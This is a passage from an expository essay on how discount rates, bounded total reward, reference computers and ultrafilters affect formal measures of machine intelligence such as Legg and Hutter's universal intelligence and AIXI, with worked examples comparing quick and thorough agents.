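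This is awkward for a measure of intelligence, because a score that depends mostly on the first cycle favors immediate success, which Legg and Hutter attribute to experience.

The result changes if the agents are older when the comparison starts. Suppose that both have already lived through m − 1 cycles of something else, and that A and B begin to earn the rewards described above in cycle m. With Hutter's version of the weights, the share that falls after B's 80 cycles of exploration is m/(m + 80). B's score is therefore

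0.2 + 0.8m/(m + 80),

which is more than 0.9 once m passes 560. With 1/i² the answer is almost the same. It is no coincidence that B also needed 560 cycles to make up its losses in the plain totals. In both cases the calculation sets a gain of 0.1 per cycle against a loss of 0.7 per cycle for 80 cycles.

So quadratic discounting ranks A first if the two agents start the task when new, and B first if they start it at age 1,000, even though each agent acts the same way in both cases. A tester who uses this discount therefore has to decide when an agent's life began. If a program has already had long training, the tester could count its age from the start of training or from the start of the test, and the two choices may give opposite rankings.

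Quadratic discounting removes the fixed horizon, but the exponent is still a choice. Hutter's analysis covers other powers of i, all of which make the horizon grow in proportion to age, but at different rates. With 1/i^1.5, the horizon is about three times the agent's age, and B wins from an age of about 260.

### When an agent keeps to its plans

An agent whose horizon changes as it gets older may keep changing its mind, depending on how the weights are attached to time.

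People do change their minds in this way. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 choose $100 immediately over $110 the next day. Such a preference is time-inconsistent, meaning that the person later disagrees with their own earlier plan. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that geometric discounting cannot produce this reversal, because the relative weight it gives two rewards depends only on the time between them, not on how far off they both are.

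Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that divides a reward t days away by 1 + t, a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. On Monday it considers two offers, 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. The first is worth 16/2 = 8 and the second 30/3 = 10, so it plans to wait for Wednesday. On Tuesday the first is worth the full 16 and the second 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

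The reversal happens because the agent measures every delay from the current day. If it used the same formula but kept measuring from Monday, on Tuesday it would still divide the first reward by 2 and the second by 3, and it would wait as planned.

Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward in cycle t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, its weights d(k, t) on present and future cycles are the original weights d(1, t) multiplied by some positive constant. This condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes every plan's score by the same factor, so the best plan stays the best. It is also necessary, because if the ratio between the weights of two future cycles changed with age, someone could build an environment with one reward in each of those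 cycles, sized so that the younger agent prefers one and the older agent prefers the other.

The rule gives different answers for two kinds of weights. Some weights are fixed to particular cycles. In quadratic discounting as Hutter defines it, for example, cycle 50 has the weight 1/50² whether the agent is at cycle 1 or cycle 49. Weights of this kind are always consistent, whatever their shape. Other weights depend only on the delay before the reward. Of these, only geometric weights are consistent, as the economist Robert Strotz found in the 1950s. This is because the ratio between the weights of two successive cycles must stay the same as the agent advances, and only a geometric sequence has a constant ratio.

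Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward rises the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that cares only about the present cycle and the next one waits, because the next cycle's reward is larger. It faces the same kind of choice in every cycle, so it never collects anything. An agent with geometric discounting eventually collects the reward, and with γ = 0.95 it waits for three cycles and takes 4/5.

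Lamont and colleagues saw similar procrastination in their simulation. Under one setting of hyperbolic discounting, the agent planned in each of 200 cycles to take the small reward once more and then start on the long route, but never did.

Miller and Yampolskiy don't regard such an agent as irrational in the economist's sense, since it always does what it most prefers at the time. They also think that an advanced AI might rewrite its own preferences to count from a fixed date. Inconsistent weights pose a more practical problem for a measure of intelligence. An agent that follows the best plan by the weights of cycle 1 can do badly by the weights of cycle 100, so the measure has no settled standard of success.

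An agent can plan consistently even if its horizon changes with age. An agent might know what rewards A's and B's methods yield and be able to start B's 80 cycles of exploration at any time. With quadratic weights, it would do best to collect 0.9 per cycle for about 1,160 cycles and then explore. It would still agree with this plan when the time came, because its horizon would have grown in a way it could foresee. With geometric weights, it would explore either immediately or never, because its horizon doesn't change and waiting gives it no new reason to explore.

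A growing horizon makes some results harder to prove. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results for a universal agent from geometric discounting to other time-consistent weights, but only if the weights fall faster than a geometric sequence. This condition bounds the horizon, which excludes the quadratic discount because its horizon keeps growing.

### Looking only at the long run

Another way to avoid choosing a horizon is to compare the agents' average reward per cycle as the number of cycles goes to infinity. This ranks B above A in the first pair of agents, since A averages 0.9 and B's average approaches 1.0. An earlier example shows what this comparison can miss.

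*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) describes an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives its choice as the reward. The best policy is to choose 1 every time. One agent chooses at random and earns 0.5 per cycle on average. The other chooses 0 for the first 100 cycles, then 1 until cycle 5,000, and chooses at random after that.

| Cycles so far | Random agent's total | Second agent's total |
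|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 4,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 502,400 |

The random agent does better in the short term and the second agent does better in the medium term. Legg and Hutter say the two are equally successful in the long run, because both end up choosing at random. Which agent we prefer depends on how much weight we give to early and late reward.

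The long-run average ranks the two agents as equal, even though the second agent, on average, keeps the 2,400-unit lead it has gained by cycle 5,000. The lead matters less and less when we divide it by the number of cycles. After a million cycles the averages are 0.5 and 0.5024, and in the limit both are 0.5. Hutter notes the general difficulty that no finite stretch at the beginning, however good or bad, affects the long-run average.

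This is a serious fault for a definition of intelligence based on quick learning, as it was with the coin-guessing agents that noticed the bias early or late. Here the average also hides the second agent's odd behavior of finding the right answer, by reasoning or by luck, and then abandoning it. One could argue that this agent is less intelligent than its total suggests, but the average doesn't support that view either, because it ranks the agent equal to one that never found the answer.

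Geometric discounting does distinguish the two agents, but a longer horizon doesn't always widen the gap between their scores. The second agent's score is γ^100 − 0.5γ^5000, which passes the random agent's 0.5 when the horizon is about 145 cycles. The score reaches about 0.92 with a horizon of 1,500 cycles, but falls to 0.5024 with a horizon of a million, because nearly all the weight then lies on cycles in which both agents guess. Quadratic discounting from the first cycle gives the second agent a score below 0.01, because almost all the weight lies on the cycles in which it chooses 0.

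Setting γ as close to 1 as possible is therefore also a choice, and it favours late performance, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

### Where a discount rate comes from

Sometimes the situation determines the discount rate. Lattimore and Hutter mention that geometric discounting makes sense for an agent that has a fixed chance of dying in each cycle and doesn't care about anything afterwards. If that chance is 1 − γ, the discounted sum is the total reward the agent can expect to collect. A and B can expect to collect the same amount when the chance of dying is about 1 in 600 per cycle. A's method is better if the chance is higher, and B's if it is lower.

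*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares how several fields weight early and late reward. Evolutionary biologists use an animal's risk of death and the growth of its population to derive the rate at which it should discount future offspring. But mortality alone predicts rates ten to a hundred times lower than researchers observe in animals and humans. Tannira and Bettencourt say that reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience.

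*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws a similar contrast between economics and reinforcement learning. Economists usually treat the discount factor, γ, as a fact about how willing a person is to give up something now for something later. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived geometric discounting from the assumptions that only relative delays matter, not calendar dates, and that people prefer an earlier reward to an equal later one. These assumptions allow any γ between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning the factor also keeps infinite sums finite and helps algorithms converge, so users often tune it to whatever works.

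None of these sources of a discount rate suits a definition of intelligence. A risk of death is part of the agent's circumstances, and a higher chance that both agents will be shut down does not make B less intelligent than A. A taste for early reward is one of the agent's preferences, and Lamont and colleagues' simulation showed that the same planner can have very different preferences. Computational convenience is a property of the algorithm. Samuelson stressed that the assumptions behind his model were arbitrary.

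Legg and Hutter conclude that geometric discounting only expresses the weighting of early against late reward as a parameter and does not solve the problem of choosing that weighting. The tie between A and B at γ = 0.9983 supports this. Choosing a higher γ means judging that a later gain of 0.1 per cycle makes up for 80 poor cycles, and choosing a lower one means judging that it does not. The reasons for either judgment have to come from outside the discount rate.

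## Legg and Hutter's measure: a bound on total reward instead of a discount rate

In the value formula a discount does two jobs. It keeps the total finite, because otherwise an agent that earned 0.9 in every cycle forever would have an infinite score, and so would an agent that earned 0.1. It also sets the temporal preference. Legg and Hutter observe that one rule can do both jobs: no environment may pay more than 1 in total, over all time, whatever the agent does. They call an environment that obeys this rule reward-summable. An agent's value in it is simply

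V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

and there is no γ to choose.

The rule excludes the two-coin game as Legg and Hutter describe it, since a player can win $1 again and again. It also excludes the environment of the quick agent A and the thorough agent B. Such an environment can satisfy the rule only if its rewards are shrunk, for example by multiplying the reward in cycle i by γ^i/Γ, since these factors add up to 1. Each value of γ gives a different reward-summable environment. With γ = 0.95, A's total is 0.90 and B's is 0.21, while with γ = 0.999, A's total is still 0.90 but B's is 0.94.

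A tester who uses a discount has to pick one way of spreading the reward over time. Legg and Hutter's measure includes every computable way, each as a separate environment. They had already written in 2006 that they wanted temporal preferences inside the model.

### The formula and the agent that maximises it

The measure, universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

π is the agent, μ (mu) is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable reward-summable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and the weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter measure K on a reference computer where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to at most 1 and Υ lies between 0 and 1.

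Υ equals the total reward an agent can expect before it is assigned a random environment to act in forever. Each environment μ is drawn with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and any leftover probability goes to an environment that gives no reward.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a few simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it fails to use even the simplest regularities. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than either. Remembering more of the history and planning two cycles ahead each raise the score further.

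Legg and Hutter illustrate planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives 16 times the reward for resting in that cycle. Over the two cycles, an agent that climbs and then slides receives more than five times as much reward as one that rests in both. Looking ahead can therefore increase an agent's total reward even when rewards halve every cycle.

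The agent with the highest possible Υ is Hutter's AIXI. In each cycle it considers every computable environment that could have produced the history so far, and weights each one by 2^(−K) times the probability of that history in that environment. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. This is the best strategy when the environment is drawn at random according to the 2^(−K) weights and the agent isn't told which one was drawn. No computer can run AIXI, because K is not computable, and *From AGI to ASI* names this as the main difficulty with both the agent and the measure.

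In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) wrote that the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI was its horizon. To show why an infinite horizon doesn't solve this, he imagined an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l days of work, where only holidays bring reward. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 and then rests for 100. An immortal agent can always earn a longer holiday by working a little longer, so it never takes a holiday and never earns any reward.

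The bound on total reward excludes Hutter's example as it stands, since the holidays would bring the total reward above 1. But the problem remains in Lattimore and Hutter's reward-summable example, where a single reward grows towards 1 while the agent waits. Without a discount, waiting another cycle always increases the total, but waiting forever yields nothing, so no policy is best. The bound does not by itself guarantee that a highest-scoring agent exists, although Legg and Hutter write the upper limit of Υ as a maximum that AIXI reaches. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) returns to an explicit discount with a finite sum, which guarantees an optimal policy in every environment if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and observations.

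### Where the temporal preference went

Υ has no discount rate, but early and late reward still count differently in it because the weights on the environments also act as weights on time.

An environment might give its total reward of 1 in a single cycle, T, if the agent has just made the right choice. A program for this environment needs a fixed part that specifies the right choice and a part that specifies T. The second part takes about K(T) bits, so the environment's weight is about 2^(−K(T)) times a constant that doesn't depend on T.

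Other environments also give reward in cycle T, but for any one computable agent they raise this figure of roughly 2^(−K(T)) by at most another constant factor. Each environment can give a total reward of at most 1, and the environments' weights sum to at most 1, so the agent's weighted rewards, summed over all cycles, cannot exceed 1. By a standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, weights that have a finite sum and that a program can approximate from below exceed 2^(−K(T)) by at most a constant factor. Υ therefore has a temporal preference, with reward in cycle T weighted by roughly 2^(−K(T)).

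Writing T in binary takes about log₂ T bits for the digits and about 2 log₂ log₂ T more to specify the number of digits. The weight is therefore at least c/(T log² T) for some constant c. For most T it is no more than 1/T, because there are too few short programs to describe most numbers.

But some enormous numbers have short descriptions. On most reference computers, 10^100 takes fewer bits to specify than an arbitrary seven-digit number, so a reward in cycle 10^100 counts for more than a reward in cycle 6,318,247. Nobody has a temporal preference like this, though it is time-consistent because each weight is fixed to a particular cycle.

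Hutter had already considered the same weights as an explicit discount, which he called the universal discount. He favoured it because it gives the longest horizon for which the reward sum is certain to be finite and a program can approximate that sum from below. The horizon grows faster than any computable function of the agent's age. Roughly, this is because a few extra bits turn a program that outputs T into one that outputs 2^T. A reward in cycle 2^T therefore keeps at least a fixed fraction of the weight of a reward in cycle T, whereas under a geometric discount it would keep almost none. The same holds for any other computable function in place of 2^T.

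Hutter also liked that environments could have the same effect as steeper discounts by giving smaller rewards later. The bound of 1 on total reward in Υ works in much the same way, except that the tester doesn't have to write the universal discount into the formula.

### The choice of reference computer

The weights depend on the computer that defines K, so the choice of computer can determine which agent scores higher, as the choice of γ did before. Suppose the only environments are the two described earlier, with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999. B earns about 0.04 more than A when γ = 0.999 and about 0.69 less when γ = 0.95. B therefore scores higher overall only if the γ = 0.999 environment has at least about 18 times the weight of the other, which requires its shortest program to be at least five bits shorter. It is easy to design a programming language in which 0.999 takes five fewer bits to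 write than 0.95, and just as easy to design one in which it takes more bits than 0.95.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent. They suggest allowing only very simple computers, and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They also report that natural choices make little difference to the order of their simple agents. This seems right when comparing an agent that learns with one that acts at random, since the learner does at least as well in almost every environment. A and B are harder to compare because each does better in some environments, so their order depends on how much weight those environments get.

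*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, identifies a more serious problem. Any computable agent, however unintelligent, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference computer. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), which uses Υ as its standard example of an intelligence measure, calls this choice "highly nontrivial".

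The bound avoids a free parameter only in the formula for value. Υ as a whole still has one, the choice of reference computer, which is much harder to interpret than a discount rate. Setting γ = 0.999, for example, gives a horizon of about 1,000 cycles.

### Does the measure favour hasty agents?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that reward-bounded environments will typically give most of their total reward in the first few cycles, because delaying a large part of it takes a longer description. Agents would then be "very hasty", trying to collect what they can before the reward runs out. A very intelligent agent might even score no better than a random one in a complex environment, if most of the reward is gone by the time it understands the pattern. The bound also permits an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing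 afterwards.

Legg and Hutter's own alternation environment illustrates the objection. The agent chooses up or down in each cycle, and in cycle k it receives 2^(−k) if its latest action differs from the one before. The amounts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, and only 1/1,024 is left after cycle 10. An agent that needs ten cycles to find the pattern has therefore missed almost everything. (Strictly, it must act twice before it can alternate, so it can never collect more than 1/4, of which 1/256 is left after cycle 10.)

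An agent that acts at random for ten cycles and then alternates perfectly forever can expect a total reward of 0.1252, while one that acts at random forever can expect 0.1250. Discovering the rule and never making another mistake therefore adds about a fifth of one per cent. An agent that alternates from the start, perhaps because someone built it that way, gets 0.25.

One reply is that the measure also contains other alternation environments. One of them gives a reward of 1/(k(k + 1)) in cycle k. These rewards also add up to 1, and their formula is hardly longer, but 1/11 of the total remains after ten cycles, about 93 times as much as in the earlier example. In other environments, rewards start only in a later cycle T, such as 1,000 or 10^100, which adds K(T) bits to the environment's description.

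For every computable discount with a finite sum, there is a constant c > 0 such that the weight 2^(−K(T)) is at least c times that discount in every cycle. Up to a constant factor, the weights in Υ therefore fall no faster than any such discount. Any weights with a finite sum have nearly all of that sum before some particular cycle, so part of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's complaint applies to every discount.

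How much this helps depends on which cycles matter. The table gives the share of the total weight after a given cycle. Because 2^(−K(T)) cannot be computed, the last row substitutes its smooth lower bound, 1/(T log² T), counted from cycle 2.

| Weights | After cycle 10 | After cycle 1,000 | After cycle 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 90% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| Quadratic, 1/T² | 6% | 0.06% | 0.00006% |
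| 1/(T log² T) | 20% | 7% | 3% |

The slow weights are much larger than the others at the millionth cycle. But only about 13 per cent of their total falls between cycle 10 and cycle 1,000, compared with 90 per cent for the geometric discount with γ = 0.99. If the agents do most of their learning in those cycles, the geometric discount gives them more credit for it. The constant c can also be tiny. So the reply shows that Υ never gives the distant future as little weight as a computable discount does, but it does not show that Υ gives much weight to rewards a few hundred cycles away, which is the range the objection concerns.

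A better reply is that the objection wrongly assumes environments must give rewards on a timetable, although this reply creates a difficulty for Legg and Hutter. Imagine a combination lock that gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent opens it, whenever that is. The program for this environment contains no date and no formula for shrinking the reward, so its description is, if anything, shorter than that of a lock whose reward declines. The environment is reward-summable, but it does not favour speed, because an agent that tries settings blindly for a billion cycles gets the same reward as one that works out the answer in twenty.

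That is the kind of success that Legg and Hutter said might not require much intelligence. Υ includes environments that reward only the right first action, which measure immediate performance; environments that give less reward the longer the agent takes, which measure speed of learning; and environments where the full reward stays available indefinitely, which measure eventual performance. How much each kind counts depends on how briefly the reference computer can describe its environments. Legg and Hutter are right that Υ tests how quickly an agent learns, but only in environments where delay reduces the reward, and no one has worked out how much of the total weight those environments carry.

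### Whether a bounded total is natural

Chess can easily satisfy a limit on total reward, since a game can give a reward of 1 for a win and then end. It is less obvious that the universe satisfies one, and Legg and Hutter asked in 2006 why it should. They answer that rewards for particular agents are not built into the universe. Reward is an interpretation of what happens, as when a person touches something hot and feels pain.

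Legg and Hutter keep reward outside the agent because an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They think the most accurate picture would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that monitors the environment and provides rewards. The limit on total reward would then apply to the goal system. They put the goal system inside the environment only to keep the framework simple.

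This answers the philosophical worry, because a scoring system can reasonably have a limit, as exam marks do. But whoever designs the goal system still has to decide how to spread a total of 1 over an unlimited future. Legg and Hutter mention geometric or harmonic discounting as simple ways to do this, and either one reintroduces the discount as a choice about each goal system.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe find it much more natural to give rewards throughout an agent's life, as reinforcement learning usually does, partly because this keeps the agent's attention. They note that the physical reward need not shrink with the numerical reward. An ape could get a banana whenever its numerical reward is above zero, however small. This would keep the ape interested, but it could not know that the first banana counts a thousand times as much as the eleventh.

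They also point out that the limit rules out scoring by average reward, because a total of at most 1 divided by a growing number of cycles goes to 0 for every agent. Their alternative lets rewards range from −1 to 1 and requires an agent acting at random to have an expected reward of 0. The average can then differ between agents, but in the long run it still doesn't reflect how quickly an agent learned.

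There is also no general method for deciding whether a program obeys the limit. A program might give a reward of 1 at the start and another 1 if some long calculation ever finishes, and we can't always tell whether it will. Legg and Joel Veness mention the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and instead use undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length. One could also stop the rewards when the total reaches 1. In the two-coin game, however, the rewards would then stop after a single $1 win, and almost every player would eventually get the same score.

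Later works disagree about whether to keep the limit on total reward. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* keeps it, leaving any discounting to the environments, and extends it to negative rewards by requiring every total to lie between −1 and 1. It has to exclude environments whose totals don't converge, such as one that gives rewards of 1 and −1 alternately forever. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) puts γ back into Legg and Hutter's formula to make it clear that the sum converges, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* also works mainly with a geometric discount. An explicit discount is evidently convenient for proving theorems about agents, and its arbitrariness does little harm there, but it matters more in a definition of intelligence.

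### Comparing agents by a vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, thinks the definition should not include a discount, because discounting involves endless arbitrary decisions with no known intrinsic relationship to intelligence. He also objects that Υ depends on the reference computer, and that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine its value, although nearly all environments are more complex.

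Alexander's alternative compares two agents directly, without giving either a score. He treats an infinite list of environments as voters. Each votes for the agent that earns the larger total reward in it, or for a tie if the totals are equal. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 changes nothing else about it.

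Turning the votes into a result is the hard part. Majority voting can produce a cycle even with three voters. If one voter ranks three agents P, Q, R, another ranks them Q, R, P and the third ranks them R, P, Q, then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by two votes to one. With an infinite list of voters, it is not even clear what a majority is.

Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that fixes in advance which sets of environments count as winning blocs. The empty set is never a winning bloc, and any set that contains a winning bloc is one too. For every set, either that set or the set of all environments outside it is a winning bloc. Finally, the environments that two winning blocs share also form a winning bloc. This last rule prevents circular rankings. If P beats Q throughout one winning bloc and Q beats R throughout another, then P beats R in every environment the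 two blocs share, and those environments form a winning bloc.

One way to satisfy the rules is to let a single environment decide every comparison. Alexander rejects such a dictatorship because no single environment can measure intelligence. His agents and environments involve no chance, so for any agent in any one environment, another agent can earn the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that with infinitely many voters, the rules can also be satisfied without a dictator. These solutions correspond to free ultrafilters, under which no finite set of environments can decide a comparison. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, and also that no one can give an explicit example.

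Let environment n be A and B's usual environment with rewards shrunk by γ = 1 − 1/n, starting from n = 2. A wins in every environment up to n = 599, and B wins in all the rest. Because A wins in only finitely many environments, B is more intelligent than A under every free ultrafilter. This would still be true if B needed a million cycles to explore instead of 80, because A's wins would still be finite in number. With this list of environments, Alexander's method amounts to judging agents by their eventual performance.

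We can now add a copy of the impatient environment with γ = 0.95 between each environment and the next on the list, with the copies differing only in some irrelevant detail. A wins in all of the copies and B still wins in nearly all of the original environments, so each agent wins in infinitely many environments. Which agent ranks first then depends on the choice of free ultrafilter.

Alexander accepts this kind of dependence. He describes the ultrafilter as a master parameter that contains many complicated choices, including those about discounting. He says it could be chosen to favour environments whose rewards taper off exponentially. He thinks a definition should leave unavoidable arbitrary choices open instead of building particular ones in. This approach lets him prove theorems that he doubts anyone could prove about Υ. One concerns a team of two agents that acts like one member if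 the first observation is an even number and like the other if it is odd. If each member is more intelligent than its counterpart in another such team, the first team is more intelligent than the second.

His approach makes it clearer than Legg and Hutter's does that someone has to choose. But the comparison still depends on time. Total reward in his environments must still converge, so each environment has its own pattern of early and late reward, and the choice of ultrafilter determines which patterns prevail. Nobody can write down a free ultrafilter, so others can't argue about that choice as they could about a stated discount rate or reference computer.

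## Eventual success and guarantees on the speed of learning

An agent faces a lock with six dials of ten digits each, which gives a million combinations. It receives no reward until it opens the lock, and then a reward of 1 in every cycle. An agent that tries the combinations in order is certain to open the lock, after about 500,000 tries on average. If it takes that long, its average reward per cycle is about 0.5 after a million cycles, 0.9995 after a billion, and 1 in the limit, which is the highest long-run average any agent can have.

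Now suppose that each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. An agent that listens can set one dial at a time and needs at most 60 tries, while an agent that ignores the clicks still needs about 500,000. Their long-run averages are equal, so measuring eventual performance does not distinguish the two agents.

### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is how much less reward an agent can expect to earn up to a given cycle than the best policy for that environment would. The best policy for the lock enters the right combination in the first cycle, so the listener's regret stays below 60, while the blind searcher's climbs to about 500,000. The long-run average does not show this difference.

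Sample complexity counts cycles rather than reward. It counts each cycle from which the agent's expected discounted reward is more than some tolerance ε below what the best policy could still get from the same position. On the lock the two measures nearly agree, since every failed try loses one unit of reward.

Regret and sample complexity can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose a quick agent A always earns 0.9 per cycle, while a thorough agent B earns 0.2 for 80 cycles and 1.0 afterwards. B's regret stops growing at 64, while A's grows for ever. Sample complexity, however, depends on the tolerance ε. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, A falls short in every cycle and B in only 79. With ε = 0.2, A never falls short, while B still does so in 75 cycles. Choosing the tolerance therefore involves deciding whether a permanent loss of 0.1 per cycle matters, which is a judgement like the choice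 of discount rate.

Regret also gives a precise meaning to Legg and Hutter's phrase "as quickly as the problem allows". In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) list the known results on the lowest regret any agent can guarantee. For a player choosing among K slot machines for T cycles, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(KT). With ten machines, and ignoring the constant factor, that is about 316 after 10,000 cycles and 3,162 after a million. An agent whose regret stays close to this limit learns about as fast as any agent could on such problems.

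By the same reasoning, blind search is a good way to open the lock that doesn't click, because if every combination is equally likely, no agent can do better than about 500,000 tries on average. We can see that the blind searcher is a poor learner only when we test it on locks that give clues.

Theorists often don't require a particular rate of learning. Leike and colleagues explain that a class of problems counts as learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that its regret divided by the number of cycles goes to zero. The blind searcher also meets this condition, so sublinear regret is still a standard of eventual performance.

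### Average and discounted reward in the far future

The eventual standard is attractive largely because it depends very little on temporal preference. In his 2006 article on discounting, Hutter compared two limits. One is the average reward over the first m cycles as m grows. The other is the discounted reward from cycle k onwards as k grows, with the remaining weights rescaled to add up to 1. He proved that, for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, the limits are equal if both exist and the weights never increase from one cycle to the next.

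Both limits are 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, whether γ is 0.5 or 0.999. A beat B for any γ below about 0.9983 when scoring started at the first cycle, but B wins under every discount Hutter allows if scoring starts late enough.

However, the two limits need not both exist. If the rewards come in runs of growing length, such as a single 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average converges to 1/2 but the geometrically discounted reward does not converge, because the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. The discounted reward is then close to 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long run of 0s. If each run is twice as long as the one before, the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, but a discount whose horizon grows fast enough gives a limit of 1/2.

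Hutter found that the relation between the two limits depends on how fast the horizon grows. If it grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted limit exists whenever the limiting average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the limiting average exists whenever the discounted limit does. With quadratic discounting, the horizon grows in proportion to age, so either both limits exist or neither does.

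*A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) applies a related fact. It studies a class of Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are environments where the next state and reward depend only on the present state and the agent's action. In this class, the best discounted reward, rescaled, is close to the best long-run average when the discount factor γ is close to 1. An algorithm can therefore plan with a discount and still do nearly as well as possible on average. This relation covers only the best achievable reward, not how long an agent takes to find the policy that earns it.

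### Which agents can do well in every environment?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether a single agent could eventually do well in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They defined two versions of this goal. Both use the gap, in each cycle, between the discounted reward that the best policy could still get from the agent's current position and the discounted reward that the agent can expect to get. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps so far goes to zero in every environment, which permits serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

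No agent can meet the strong version under any computable discount. The proof starts with an environment in which "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment looks identical to this agent, but in it a long enough run of "down" after that point unlocks a reward of 1 for ever. For example, with γ = 0.95 and a run of five unpaid cycles, going down is worth 0.77, but the agent keeps collecting 0.5 and never discovers the larger reward.

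Weak optimality lets an agent keep exploring, and Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that achieves it under geometric discounting. At cycle k, the agent starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts about log k cycles. Around cycle 1,000, it explores about 0.7 per cent of the time, in bursts of about seven cycles. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, while the share of time spent exploring goes to zero.

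With the quadratic weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no such balance is possible. The horizon is as long as the agent's life so far, so an agent of age 1,000 may need to explore for another 1,000 cycles to find out whether something better exists. Exploration takes up too much of the agent's life if it keeps doing this, but it may miss a permanent reward if it stops. Even the weaker guarantee therefore fails under this discount, which Hutter recommended because it does not impose a time scale.

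No deterministic computer program can be weakly optimal either. An environment can run a copy of the program and give a reward of 1 only for a different action from the one the copy chooses. The program then never receives a reward, although a reward of 1 is available in every cycle. Lattimore and Hutter point out that such an environment is about as complex as the program it defeats, and that the world is not generally adversarial in this way.

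An agent that acts at random some of the time can escape the argument against strong optimality. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe one called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its probability of exploring approaches zero but never reaches it. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t in cycle t explores about seven times on average between cycle 1,000 and cycle 1,000,000, another seven by cycle 1,000,000,000, and so on without end. Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided its horizon stays bounded.

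| Agent | Discount | Strongly optimal? | Weakly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable, never random | Any computable discount | No | No |
| Uncomputable, never random | Geometric | No | Possible |
| Uncomputable, never random | 1/(k(k + 1)) | No | No |
| Inq (uncomputable, partly random) | Geometric, or another with a bounded horizon | Yes | Yes |

None of these guarantees includes a limit on how long learning takes. Leike and colleagues proved a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for one horizon as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. They think a definite rate of learning is probably impossible for such a large class of environments. A guarantee of eventual success with no known time limit is of little use to someone who regards intelligence as fast learning.

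### Why prediction is easier than action

Predictors can have much better guarantees. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that starts by giving every computable source of data a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the source's Kolmogorov complexity. It then lowers the weight of sources that fit the data badly, and predicts using a weighted average of the sources' predictions.

To see why this predictor learns quickly, suppose the data come from a source with no randomness. The predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), because the true source has that much weight from the start. This probability is also the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct symbol. Whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most K times. For a source of 100 bits, the limit is 100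 times, however long the sequence.

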